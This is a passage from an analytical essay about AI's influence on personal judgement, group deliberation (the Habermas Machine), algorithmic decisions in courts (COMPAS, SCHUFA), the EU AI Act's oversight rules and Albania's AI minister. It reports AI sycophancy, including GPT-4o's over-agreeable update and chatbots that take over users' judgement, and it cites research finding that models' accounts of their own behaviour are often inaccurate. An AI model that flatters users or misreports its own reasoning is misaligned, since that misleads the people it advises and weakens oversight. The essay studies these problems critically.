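Another test is whether she would have endorsed it before she began. That would catch many bad cases, since few people set out to have a chatbot write what they say to their spouse. But it would also rule out some good ones. Suppose her husband really is controlling, and she learned to see it by talking to Claude. She would have angrily dismissed the idea a year earlier, when being misled about him and coming to understand him would have looked the same to her.

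Another possibility is to tell her how the AI influenced her and see whether she still approves. Askell and colleagues use a related test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, something has probably gone wrong. The wife could learn, for example, that Claude had never heard her husband's side, that it had agreed with nearly everything she said, and that it might have agreed just as readily with him. She can use this information even if Claude has changed her views. But telling her works only if somebody can describe the influence accurately, and Johnson and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their own behaviour often don't match what produced it.

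Her sister might be a better judge. She knew the wife before, she has met the husband, and no chatbot has shaped her opinion of either. Although she has her own interests and the husband's dislike of her would probably bias her, she is unlikely to make the same errors as Claude, so talking to her is a real check on Claude's judgment. The rules on real-world ties and other sources of support serve this purpose as well as protecting people from loneliness.

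This is less troubling for code, because a woman who has a chatbot write her software can judge as well as ever whether she minds relying on it. If she relies on it to understand other people and to know what she wants, she may lose the judgement she needs to reconsider. The standard of endorsed reliance is therefore most dependable for technical help and least dependable for relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of potential distortion. For relationships, the standard would need support from outside the conversation, such as a period without the chatbot or the opinion of someone who knows her.

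### What people say they want to keep for themselves

Surveys offer another way to find out what people endorse, outside any particular conversation. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults what role AI should have in various activities for its report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Most accepted a role for AI in forecasting the weather and developing medicines. But nearly three quarters said it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love.

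In conversations with Claude, some people asked it to interpret dreams, tarot cards and divine signs. One group treated it as their main spiritual authority, having dismissed religious leaders or put off seeing them. Others asked "does he love me?" When people let Claude decide what they should do, the most common subject was relationships.

This doesn't prove that people act against their own stated wishes. Claude's users are not a representative sample of American adults, and those who ask it about God may well belong to the quarter who see nothing wrong with that. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle also made up less than 8% of the total. Even people who object to AI in these roles and use it that way aren't necessarily inconsistent. Pew asked about the role AI should play in general, and someone could think society would be better off without AI matchmakers but still consult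 one after a confusing first date.

The survey gives a reason to doubt that use alone reveals what people want. If a million people ask a chatbot about their marriages, some may want a verdict, some may want company, and some may have nobody else awake to talk to. The company that runs it could mistake all of this for demand for verdicts. Anthropic found that many of the people who relied most heavily on Claude had some human support, but with gaps that Claude filled. To learn whether they wanted to rely on it so much, researchers would have to ask them, preferably more than once. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews for this.

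### The answer that pleases

Both companies have a financial reason to give people the reply they like. A wife who hears that her husband might have a point can switch to a competitor's app. OpenAI recognises this risk and, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), commits to optimising for benefit to the user rather than for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

The way developers train chatbots can create this pressure without anyone intending it. Developers collect people's judgements about which answers are better and use them to build a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. They then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. People usually judge answers immediately, so a message can score highly on Monday even if the wife will regret it on Thursday.

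Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favours disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to lead a chatbot to take over someone's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and scored the answers with the preference model. Choosing the highest-scoring answers had little effect on how common disempowering replies were. This is better than user ratings would suggest, since users rated disempowering conversations more favourably, but it also means that training with this model would do little to remove the problem. The result is only approximate, because the prompts were artificial and the grader was the one that sometimes accepted "but you know best".

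Written rules have not always prevented sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their makers' documents, cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI has since built to check whether its models follow the Model Spec. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. It also admits that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss dependence that builds up over many.

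Smaller changes are harder to assess. In March 2026 OpenAI updated one of its models to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which seem designed to keep people reading. Earlier that month it had reduced "unnecessary" caveats that interrupt the flow of conversation, citing feedback from users. Many caveats are worth cutting, but the wife might find a caveat like "I have only heard your side" both the most irritating and the most useful sentence in the reply.

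Sharma and colleagues suggest training models on how people fare in the long run instead of how satisfied they are at the time. A chatbot could also check in with its users occasionally. Asking the wife a month later whether she was glad she sent the message would reveal regrets that an immediate thumbs up would not. But if she still held a false belief about her husband, she would say the advice had been excellent, so the question would not expose the error.

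## An AI that writes a group's common position

An AI mediator can collect the views of everyone involved before it writes anything, whereas a chatbot that advises a wife about her marriage usually has only her side. The best-known example of an AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to help people who disagree find a statement they can all support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, describes the system's design and the results of its trials. The researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

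### How the machine writes a statement

Participants work in groups of about five. Each person has five minutes to write a paragraph giving their opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?", usually with their reasons. They write in private and never talk to one another.

A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 possible group statements. A second, smaller model then predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote. It resembles the preference models that developers use to train chatbots, except that it gives every draft a separate score for each person. Tessler and colleagues trained it on rankings by earlier participants, so that the gap between two scores corresponds to the chance that someone prefers one draft to the other. If drafts *a* and *b* have scores *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ for a particular person, then

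chance that the person prefers *a* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winning draft. The machine repeats the whole process several times, so the group receives several winning drafts. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's first statement. Each person then writes a private criticism of it. The machine uses the criticisms, along with the original paragraphs, to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they say whether they prefer the first statement or the revised one. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. The criticism and revision could continue for more rounds, but the experiments stopped after one.

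### A vote among three people

Suppose the father, his daughter and her brother use the machine to decide about his care, and it produces only three drafts. In the first, he stays at home as he is. In the second, he stays at home with a live-in carer for a trial of three months. In the third, he moves to a care home. The second model predicts these rankings:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
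|---|---|---|---|
| Father | No change | Live-in carer | Care home |
| Daughter | Care home | Live-in carer | No change |
| Brother | Live-in carer | Care home | No change |

Counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. The live-in carer wins because it beats both alternatives by two to one. The daughter and her brother prefer it to no change, and the father and the brother prefer it to the care home.

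In larger groups, majority preferences can form a cycle, with most people preferring the first draft to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. With three drafts, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest of these majorities. It also keeps near-identical drafts from taking votes from each other. If the language model wrote two such drafts about a live-in carer, counting only first choices could split their supporters and let another draft win.

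The rankings in the table are only predictions. Suppose the brother's paragraph was mostly about money, and the model wrongly concluded that he would prefer the care home to the live-in carer. The care home would then beat both other drafts by two to one. He could correct the mistake when the family ranked the finalists, but only if the live-in carer was still among them. Otherwise he would have to point out the mistake in his criticism.

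Family members could also try to influence the result by misrepresenting their views. The method counts rankings and ignores strength of feeling, so the daughter would gain little by exaggerating how much she dislikes leaving her father at home. She might still gain by misstating her order of preference. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system assumes people are sincere, and that some might learn to manipulate it with repeated use.

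### Statements that people preferred

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one, they randomly chose one member from each of 75 groups to act as mediator. The mediators received some training and earned a bonus whenever their group liked their statement best. The other members compared each mediator's statement with one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

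That is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements also averaged 126 words against the mediators' 105, and participants tended to like longer statements. They still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

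The participants' criticisms improved the statements. In three further experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine used them for only some of the revisions. Participants ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher, which means the criticisms contained information the machine had not worked out from the opinions.

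The experiments also measured how much each group agreed before and after. If four out of five people supported a position and one opposed it, the group's agreement was 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. However, in 60% of rounds, participants reported that their view had not changed at all.

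A separate comparison group of 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. But they could not reply to each other, so the machine's groups outperformed only an exchange of written opinions, which is a much weaker test than comparing them with groups that talked. Live groups may converge without much help. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, a 2026 paper on groups allocating money to charity, reports that consensus rose by 28.9 points in groups with no facilitation strategy and by 26.4 points with one of the strategies tested. The two papers measured agreement differently, so their gains are not directly comparable.

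The Habermas Machine's results also come from old models, since both of its parts are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. Current models could probably write better drafts, but they are not necessarily better at predicting what each person will support. Tessler and colleagues found that their small, specially trained system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger, newer Google model that was given only instructions and no special training.

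### Minorities and a virtual assembly

An AI could gain wide support for its statements by simply favoring the majority's view. To check whether this had happened, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, and placed every opinion and group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced each statement. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so their criticisms seem to have had a disproportionately large influence on the revisions.

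People's views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Including a minority's view in a statement does not stop the minority from losing members, though some of them may have had good reasons to change their minds.

The last trial was a virtual citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people discuss public issues. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in the spring of 2023 and considered nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again, and there was some evidence that opinion across the assembly moved in one direction on five of the questions.

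| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three was weaker, and views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine had influenced people by writing statements that leaned to one side, and found no significant link. Their measure captured only whether a statement leaned for or against a position, so it would not have detected one that was balanced overall but left out an important reason, such as what a shorter prison sentence means for a victim.

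### Who did the deliberating?

Deliberation normally means that people weigh reasons together before they decide. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine leaves people only to produce opinions and rate them. Each person does this alone, so nobody has to answer anyone else. In the family's case, the father and daughter might approve the same statement even though he never heard her describe finding him on the kitchen floor and she never had to respond to his account of what the house meant to him.

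In between, the machine decides which reasons belong together, what compromise might work and how to word it. Much of the judgement in a negotiation lies in these decisions, because someone has to think of the three-month trial before anybody can vote for it. Tessler and colleagues reported in 2026 that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's support for the statements. In that step, the system predicts people's judgements of the drafts before they have seen them.

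Human mediators do much of this too. A divorce mediator may go back and forth between two rooms and write a settlement that neither spouse thought of. Tessler and colleagues call their procedure caucus mediation, after the private meetings such mediators hold. In an exploratory analysis, they found that views converged about as much when the group preferred the human mediator's statement as when it preferred the machine's. The objection that participants never address one another therefore applies to caucus mediation in general. But spouses can ask a human mediator why she proposed selling the house, while participants in these experiments could only criticise the machine's text and wait for another.

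Defenders of the system can point out that people still supplied all the opinions, ranked the finalists and wrote criticisms that made a measurable difference. Tessler and colleagues report that participants in surveys usually felt they had affected the result, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. *Democratic AI Is Possible*, a 2024 paper on democratic control of AI, suggests that having to write a criticism pushes people to consider underlying reasons, even though the process is tightly controlled. Privacy can also help. The father might admit on paper that he is frightened of falling but never say so in front of his children.

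On this evidence, the participants did some of the deliberating by giving reasons and responding to a proposal, while the machine weighed the reasons against each other. How much it matters that the machine did the weighing depends on what the group needs. Five flatmates who want a cleaning rota may need only an acceptable text. The family has to live with its decision, and may have to change it if the carer leaves or the father falls again. A conversation would give them a better idea of what each could accept then. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they do not trust each other.

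### Agreement and good judgement

The machine's training rewarded statements that people endorsed, and people can all endorse a mistake. If the whole family believes that the father fell because of a loose rug, the machine may produce a unanimous statement about removing the rug, even though his blood pressure medicine caused the fall. Tessler and colleagues say that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement, because the system does not check facts. Their virtual assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear. The rise in agreement doesn't show whether the participants' views became wiser.

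Some critics object to agreement as the goal. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 paper that reviews the dispute, reports his point that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. The design's defenders reply that common ground can include an accurate account of a disagreement. For example, the machine might write "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and people could then vote on Y or keep discussing it. This is a good use of the machine if it reports the disagreement as sharply as the participants feel it, but a vague sentence that everyone can accept would also score well.

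Whoever sets the question also influences the outcome. A language model generated the trial questions from examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that the AI system helped define the political agenda in this way. This does little harm in an experiment, but in a real dispute the choice of question could decide much of the result. If the family's question is "Which care home should he move to?", they can't vote for him to stay at home, however fair the vote is.

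### From five people to a thousand

The best argument for the machine is that far more people could take part. A thousand people cannot all talk to one another, and they cannot give reasons or react to a proposal in an ordinary poll. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five, but estimate that a newer model could process a thousand opinions at once.

Their later paper goes too far in saying that a human could not combine even twenty opinions, since officials regularly summarise large public consultations. But AI can save officials time. An AI tool in Cambridge, England, roughly halved the time needed to analyse written replies to a consultation, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026).

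The result is harder to check when the group is large. A participant in a group of five can read the statement and notice that her point is missing. In a group of a thousand, she cannot tell whether the AI left out the views of 200 people or added a view that nobody held. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing the thousand into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would write a statement for each table, combine those statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results into one. People could inspect the statements at each stage.

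This would make the process easier to follow, but it could also lose a widely shared concern. Suppose 100 of the thousand residents depend on a late bus, with one at each table. If every table's statement leaves out its one bus user's concern, that concern disappears at the first stage, although a tenth of the town shares it. If a machine processed all the opinions together, the concern would appear a hundred times. The designers would need to track such points separately or let people restore them later.

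Time is also a constraint for larger groups, because participants still have to read drafts and come back to criticise them. *Habermolt*, a 2026 paper, proposes AI representatives that deliberate in people's place. They would take over most of what participants still did in the Habermas Machine trials. The daughter's representative might predict her objections well, but she herself would not have considered anyone else's.

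People may not want this kind of help. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 paper, describes a study in which 1,850 Germans assessed possible uses of AI in deliberation. They were less willing to join a discussion that AI would facilitate, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen any AI output, so their reluctance might fade with experience, or grow if the first statement they saw misrepresented them.

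### A map of opinions

On Polis, an online platform for large discussions, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups people who vote similarly and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across them, but it doesn't write a group statement.

Suppose a town uses Polis to discuss care for the elderly. One group of voters wants higher local taxes to pay for more carers, and another opposes any increase. Yet 85% of the first group and 80% of the second agree that nobody should have to choose a care home within a week of leaving hospital. The map shows the council that the groups disagree about taxes, but that it would have wide support for giving people more time to choose. The map does not include a compromise on taxes, so people have to find one themselves.

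Polis can handle large numbers of participants. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that more than 18,000 people took part in a 2024 Finnish consultation that used it. But as Tessler and colleagues point out, votes on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind them. Two people may both vote against a tax rise, one because she cannot afford it and the other because he thinks the council wastes money. Asking each of them to write a paragraph would reveal these different reasons.

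A Polis map also leaves the synthesis to people, but not necessarily to the people who voted. If a council official writes the conclusion alone, the residents have no more part in that step than they would with the Habermas Machine, and they may not even get to criticise the draft.

One way to involve them is to use technology to collect views widely and then have a smaller group talk. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the British think tank Demos, describes its trial of this in Camden, a London borough. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. A group of 41, chosen at random to reflect the borough's population, then discussed the subject over three online sessions. The plan was to put the group's ideas to the wider public and bring the responses back to the group, which would reach the final conclusions. Part of the discussion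 was audio-only, and several members said they would have preferred to see each other.

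## Public decisions and the point where advice becomes a ruling

The Camden group could make proposals, but an official still has to decide. An official who uses AI is usually legally responsible for what she signs, even when a computer supplied most of the answer. A judge can weigh a risk score against everything else in the file or adopt it with little thought, and the signed order may look the same either way. Courts in the United States and the European Union have had to work out when such advice becomes the decision, and they looked at different evidence.

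### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The judge then received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a program designed by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and a new violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three.

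The judge told Loomis that the assessment identified him as "at high risk to the community." The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis challenged the use of the scores, arguing that he could not check their accuracy because Northpointe keeps its method secret, that they described a group of offenders and not him, and that they took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. She may consider them when deciding whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community, but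 they cannot be the deciding factor. She must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Any report with COMPAS scores must also include written warnings to the judge that the method is secret, that some studies have raised concerns about whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Other required warnings are that Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing, and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. For example, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a failed period of supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent.

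The limits are hard to apply together. A judge may use a score to help decide whether an offender can stay in the community, but not to decide whether he goes to prison. If probation and prison are the only options, these are the same decision. The court also allows judges to use low scores to keep people out of prison, so an offender with a high score may go to prison partly because his score was not low.

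It is also hard to know whether a score was the deciding factor. The judge said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. He may have been right, since the crime and Loomis's record pointed the same way. But he was defending a sentence he had already passed, and people often don't notice how much a computer's answer has influenced them. He had also listed Loomis's history and the risk assessment as separate reasons. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so he may have counted the same facts twice.

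Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack said that judges may "consider" COMPAS alongside other factors but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. This is close to the difference between augmentation and substitution, but she did not explain how an appeal court could tell whether a judge had considered the tool or relied on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the Supreme Court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. A busy trial judge is unlikely to find out more.

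### A credit score that counted as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but called the weighting of the factors a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, decide on contracts.

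The dispute centred on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

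In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) asked whether a score could itself be such a decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. Its reasoning had three steps:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
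2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically from personal data, so the processing was solely automated.
3. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies for a loan, a low score leads the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.

The Court concluded that the score counts as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it said, companies could get round Article 22 by splitting the work. Applicants could then be left without the explanation they were entitled to, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank generally wouldn't know the logic behind the score.

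The Wisconsin court accepted a judge's account of his own reasoning, while the CJEU considered what usually happened to people with low scores. Under the European test, a score that the bank nearly always follows is a decision rather than advice, even if an employee signs off on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* draws the same conclusion. The two courts also treated secrecy differently. Loomis could check the answers that went into his score, but the Wisconsin court's only response to the secrecy of the method was to require a warning to judges. If Article 22 applies, the person affected has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

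The ruling did not ban credit scores. As the law firm Michalsons notes, the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether national law authorised this kind of scoring. The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score before it draws "strongly" on it, so a bank that refused 70% of applicants with low scores might or might not meet that test.

### When the overseer usually agrees

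Many rules address this problem by requiring a human overseer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

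The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and tools that help judges apply the law. The duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses like these, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

An overseer could comply with Article 14 and still approve everything, because the article concerns what she is able to do. Agreeing with the system most of the time is not a fault in itself, since a good system is usually right. Suppose an AI system assesses whether an official should grant or refuse each of 1,000 benefit claims, and gets 950 right. Three reviewers check the results.

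| Reviewer | Results overruled | Mistakes corrected | Right results spoiled | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every mistake | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Overrules at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | about 905 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 |

The reviewer who finds every mistake and the one who overrules at random both agree with the system 95% of the time, so the quality of their work can't be judged by how often they agree with it. Similarly, a bank that uses SCHUFA's scores and refuses nearly everyone with a low one may have followed the scores blindly, or it may have examined each application and found the score justified. The CJEU didn't need to determine which, because an applicant with a low score had almost no chance either way. Anyone assessing whether human review adds anything would need to find out.

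It is a warning sign when staff never disagree with a risk score. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the score doesn't account for. If an office went a year without disagreeing, its manager would have good reason to ask whether staff were reading the files. But if the department turned the 10% into a quota, staff could meet it by overruling scores at random.

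A better check would be to mix files with deliberately wrong results into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch. A benefits office could do this because it can establish the right answer to a claim, but a court could not do it for sentences, which have no agreed right answer. A court could still ask judges to write down a provisional sentence before they see the score, which would show how often the score changes their minds.

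Oversight also takes time. According to Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, planned to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Spending one hour checking each of those 100,000 deletions would occupy 50 full-time staff for a year. A much smaller team could do little more than approve lists.

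The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* reports that AI tools in American state and local government can increase workers' individual responsibility while making decisions worse. A caseworker with two minutes to review each file would be held responsible for mistakes she had no real chance of finding. The duty to oversee can therefore work only if someone measures whether overseers catch mistakes and gives them enough time to do so.

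### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. According to the Greek outlet Reporter, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, but the government gave no details of how people would oversee it.

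Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella. In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he says the government is delegating only the job of processing data and providing answers quickly, not final decisions. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* also notes that Diella will not handle procurement alone.

Diella seems to have decided very little so far. It has addressed parliament, and it presented a plan for centralised purchasing in a video message described in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. In October 2026, more than a year after its appointment, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying that public procurement would start using AI that autumn. If so, Diella awarded no contracts in its first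 year as minister. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has meanwhile announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella.

The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and suggested the programmer. Prosecutors have since put the head of the state agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a corruption case. El País reports that the allegations range from rigging tenders to kidnapping and intimidating a technology businessman to make him withdraw from a tender. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for an embezzlement scheme. These are accusations against people, and none of these reports describes a contract that Diella itself awarded corruptly.

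The case for using AI here is still serious. Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone, and an AI system has no relatives to favour. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* argues that human oversight alone is unlikely to keep a team of 20 people 99.99% free of bribery and deception, and that well-designed AI could provide the monitoring needed. But an AI that scores bids fairly would not help the businessman in the prosecutors' allegations, because it would detect only that one company had not bid. Corrupt officials could also write a tender's requirements to suit a friend's company, which would then have an advantage even if the AI applied them impartially.

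An AI that awards contracts also gives great power to whoever controls it. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuses. Someone who wanted to corrupt a thousand tenders might once have had to bribe dozens of officials, but could now try to bribe one administrator. Investigators can ask an official why she chose a particular company. With an AI system, they would need records of its instructions and data, and the suspects might be the people who keep those records.

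AI could reduce corruption without awarding contracts itself. OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* lists detecting improper transactions and assessing integrity risks among AI's uses in government. Such a system might flag a company that had won nine tenders in a row, each time after its only rival withdrew. An official would then have to investigate or explain why she hadn't, so a named person would still be answerable. Officials could still agree to ignore the warnings, but that would be harder if auditors or journalists could see them too.

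### From summarising experts to replacing them

Albania publicly announced its AI minister, but AI could also gain influence over government without an announcement. In their entry for the competition on the automation of wisdom, Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley propose that institutions such as RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, start building AI decision support. As AI Impacts summarises the plan, the systems would at first mostly summarise and clarify the views of human experts. Later they might guide and reframe the experts' discussions, and eventually "largely constitute" the expert conversation that informs a government's decisions. Acharya and Gertz-Billingsley assume that developers will gradually solve problems such as invented answers, bias and misleading accounts of the system's reasoning.

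AI is already familiar in the early stage of public decisions. Cambridge has used it to analyse replies to a consultation, and RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) recommends that state and local governments use it to process large amounts of information and take on administrative work in short-staffed offices.

Suppose a minister responsible for flood defences adopts an AI system for policy advice. In the first year, it summarises reports by twelve engineers, hydrologists and economists, and she can phone any of them. A few years later, it points out that they have been arguing about the height of a sea wall without asking whether the town should move inland, so the ministry lets it set the agenda for their meetings. The experts then find little to correct in its drafts, and the ministry invites four of them instead of twelve. Later, the ministry consults them only about unusual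 cases. Eventually, the minister reads an AI-written debate between several positions and chooses one.

None of these changes looks like a transfer of power. Each one saves money or improves the advice, and the ministry could reverse it the following year. Parliament passes no law, and the minister still signs every decision. But by the end she has nobody outside the system who knows enough to tell her when it is wrong. The twelve experts have retired or found other work, younger people have had little reason to train for their jobs, and rebuilding the group would take years. Some researchers fear that people could lose influence across a whole society in the same gradual way.

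Ministers have always depended on advisers, since few could design a sea wall themselves. But human experts disagree with one another, a parliamentary committee can question them separately, and occasionally one resigns and tells the newspapers why. If every ministry used the same AI model, it could make the same mistake in flood defence, transport and housing at once, and the ministries' agreement would make the mistake look like a well-supported conclusion.

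Neither court's approach would work well here. Article 22 protects individuals from automated decisions about themselves, so it does not cover a flood policy. No one could establish a pattern of reliance either, since a minister may decide on only a few sea walls in her career. She could follow the Wisconsin rule and give independent reasons for her choice, but she would have found most of those reasons in the AI's briefing.

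A government that relies on AI advice could have a small group of experts work on some questions without the AI, then compare their advice with the AI's. This would preserve some human expertise and give the minister a second opinion. But the group would look like a waste of money while it agreed with the AI, so a finance ministry would probably want to cut it just when the government relied on the AI most.

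### Answering for a system

Human decision-makers are often inconsistent. The Wisconsin court said many decisions in criminal justice, such as how long supervision should last, have been left to a judge's intuition or an officer's usual practice. A program like COMPAS applies the same method to everyone, but it also repeats its errors. The court cited the news organisation ProPublica, which analysed about 10,000 defendants in Florida and found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. ProPublica could look for the pattern because one program had scored thousands of people. A similar bias spread across a hundred judges would be harder to find.

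A program's errors show up across many cases, so it makes sense to hold someone responsible for the system as a whole as well as for single decisions. A minister cannot read every tender, with or without AI, but she can be responsible for the criteria the system applies, regular tests of its results, a complaints procedure that leads to a fresh human decision, and switching the system off if it fails. She would need to know how the system works to do this, and Northpointe and SCHUFA both kept the workings of theirs secret. A government that buys an AI system could require the seller, in the contract, to disclose how it works to government auditors.

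Even an excellent record would not give an AI system the right to govern. Wisdom of Crowds' *The People v the Oracle* asks when someone will argue that the people should no longer rule because AI knows more than they do. The article describes technocracy as a society in which people may choose the ends but must leave the means to experts. That division is hard to maintain even in procurement. A system that awards a school-meals contract has to weigh price against food quality and local jobs, and the weights are a political choice. If voters can find out what the weights were, they can remove the government that chose them, though they can't remove Diella.

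## AI that does philosophy for people

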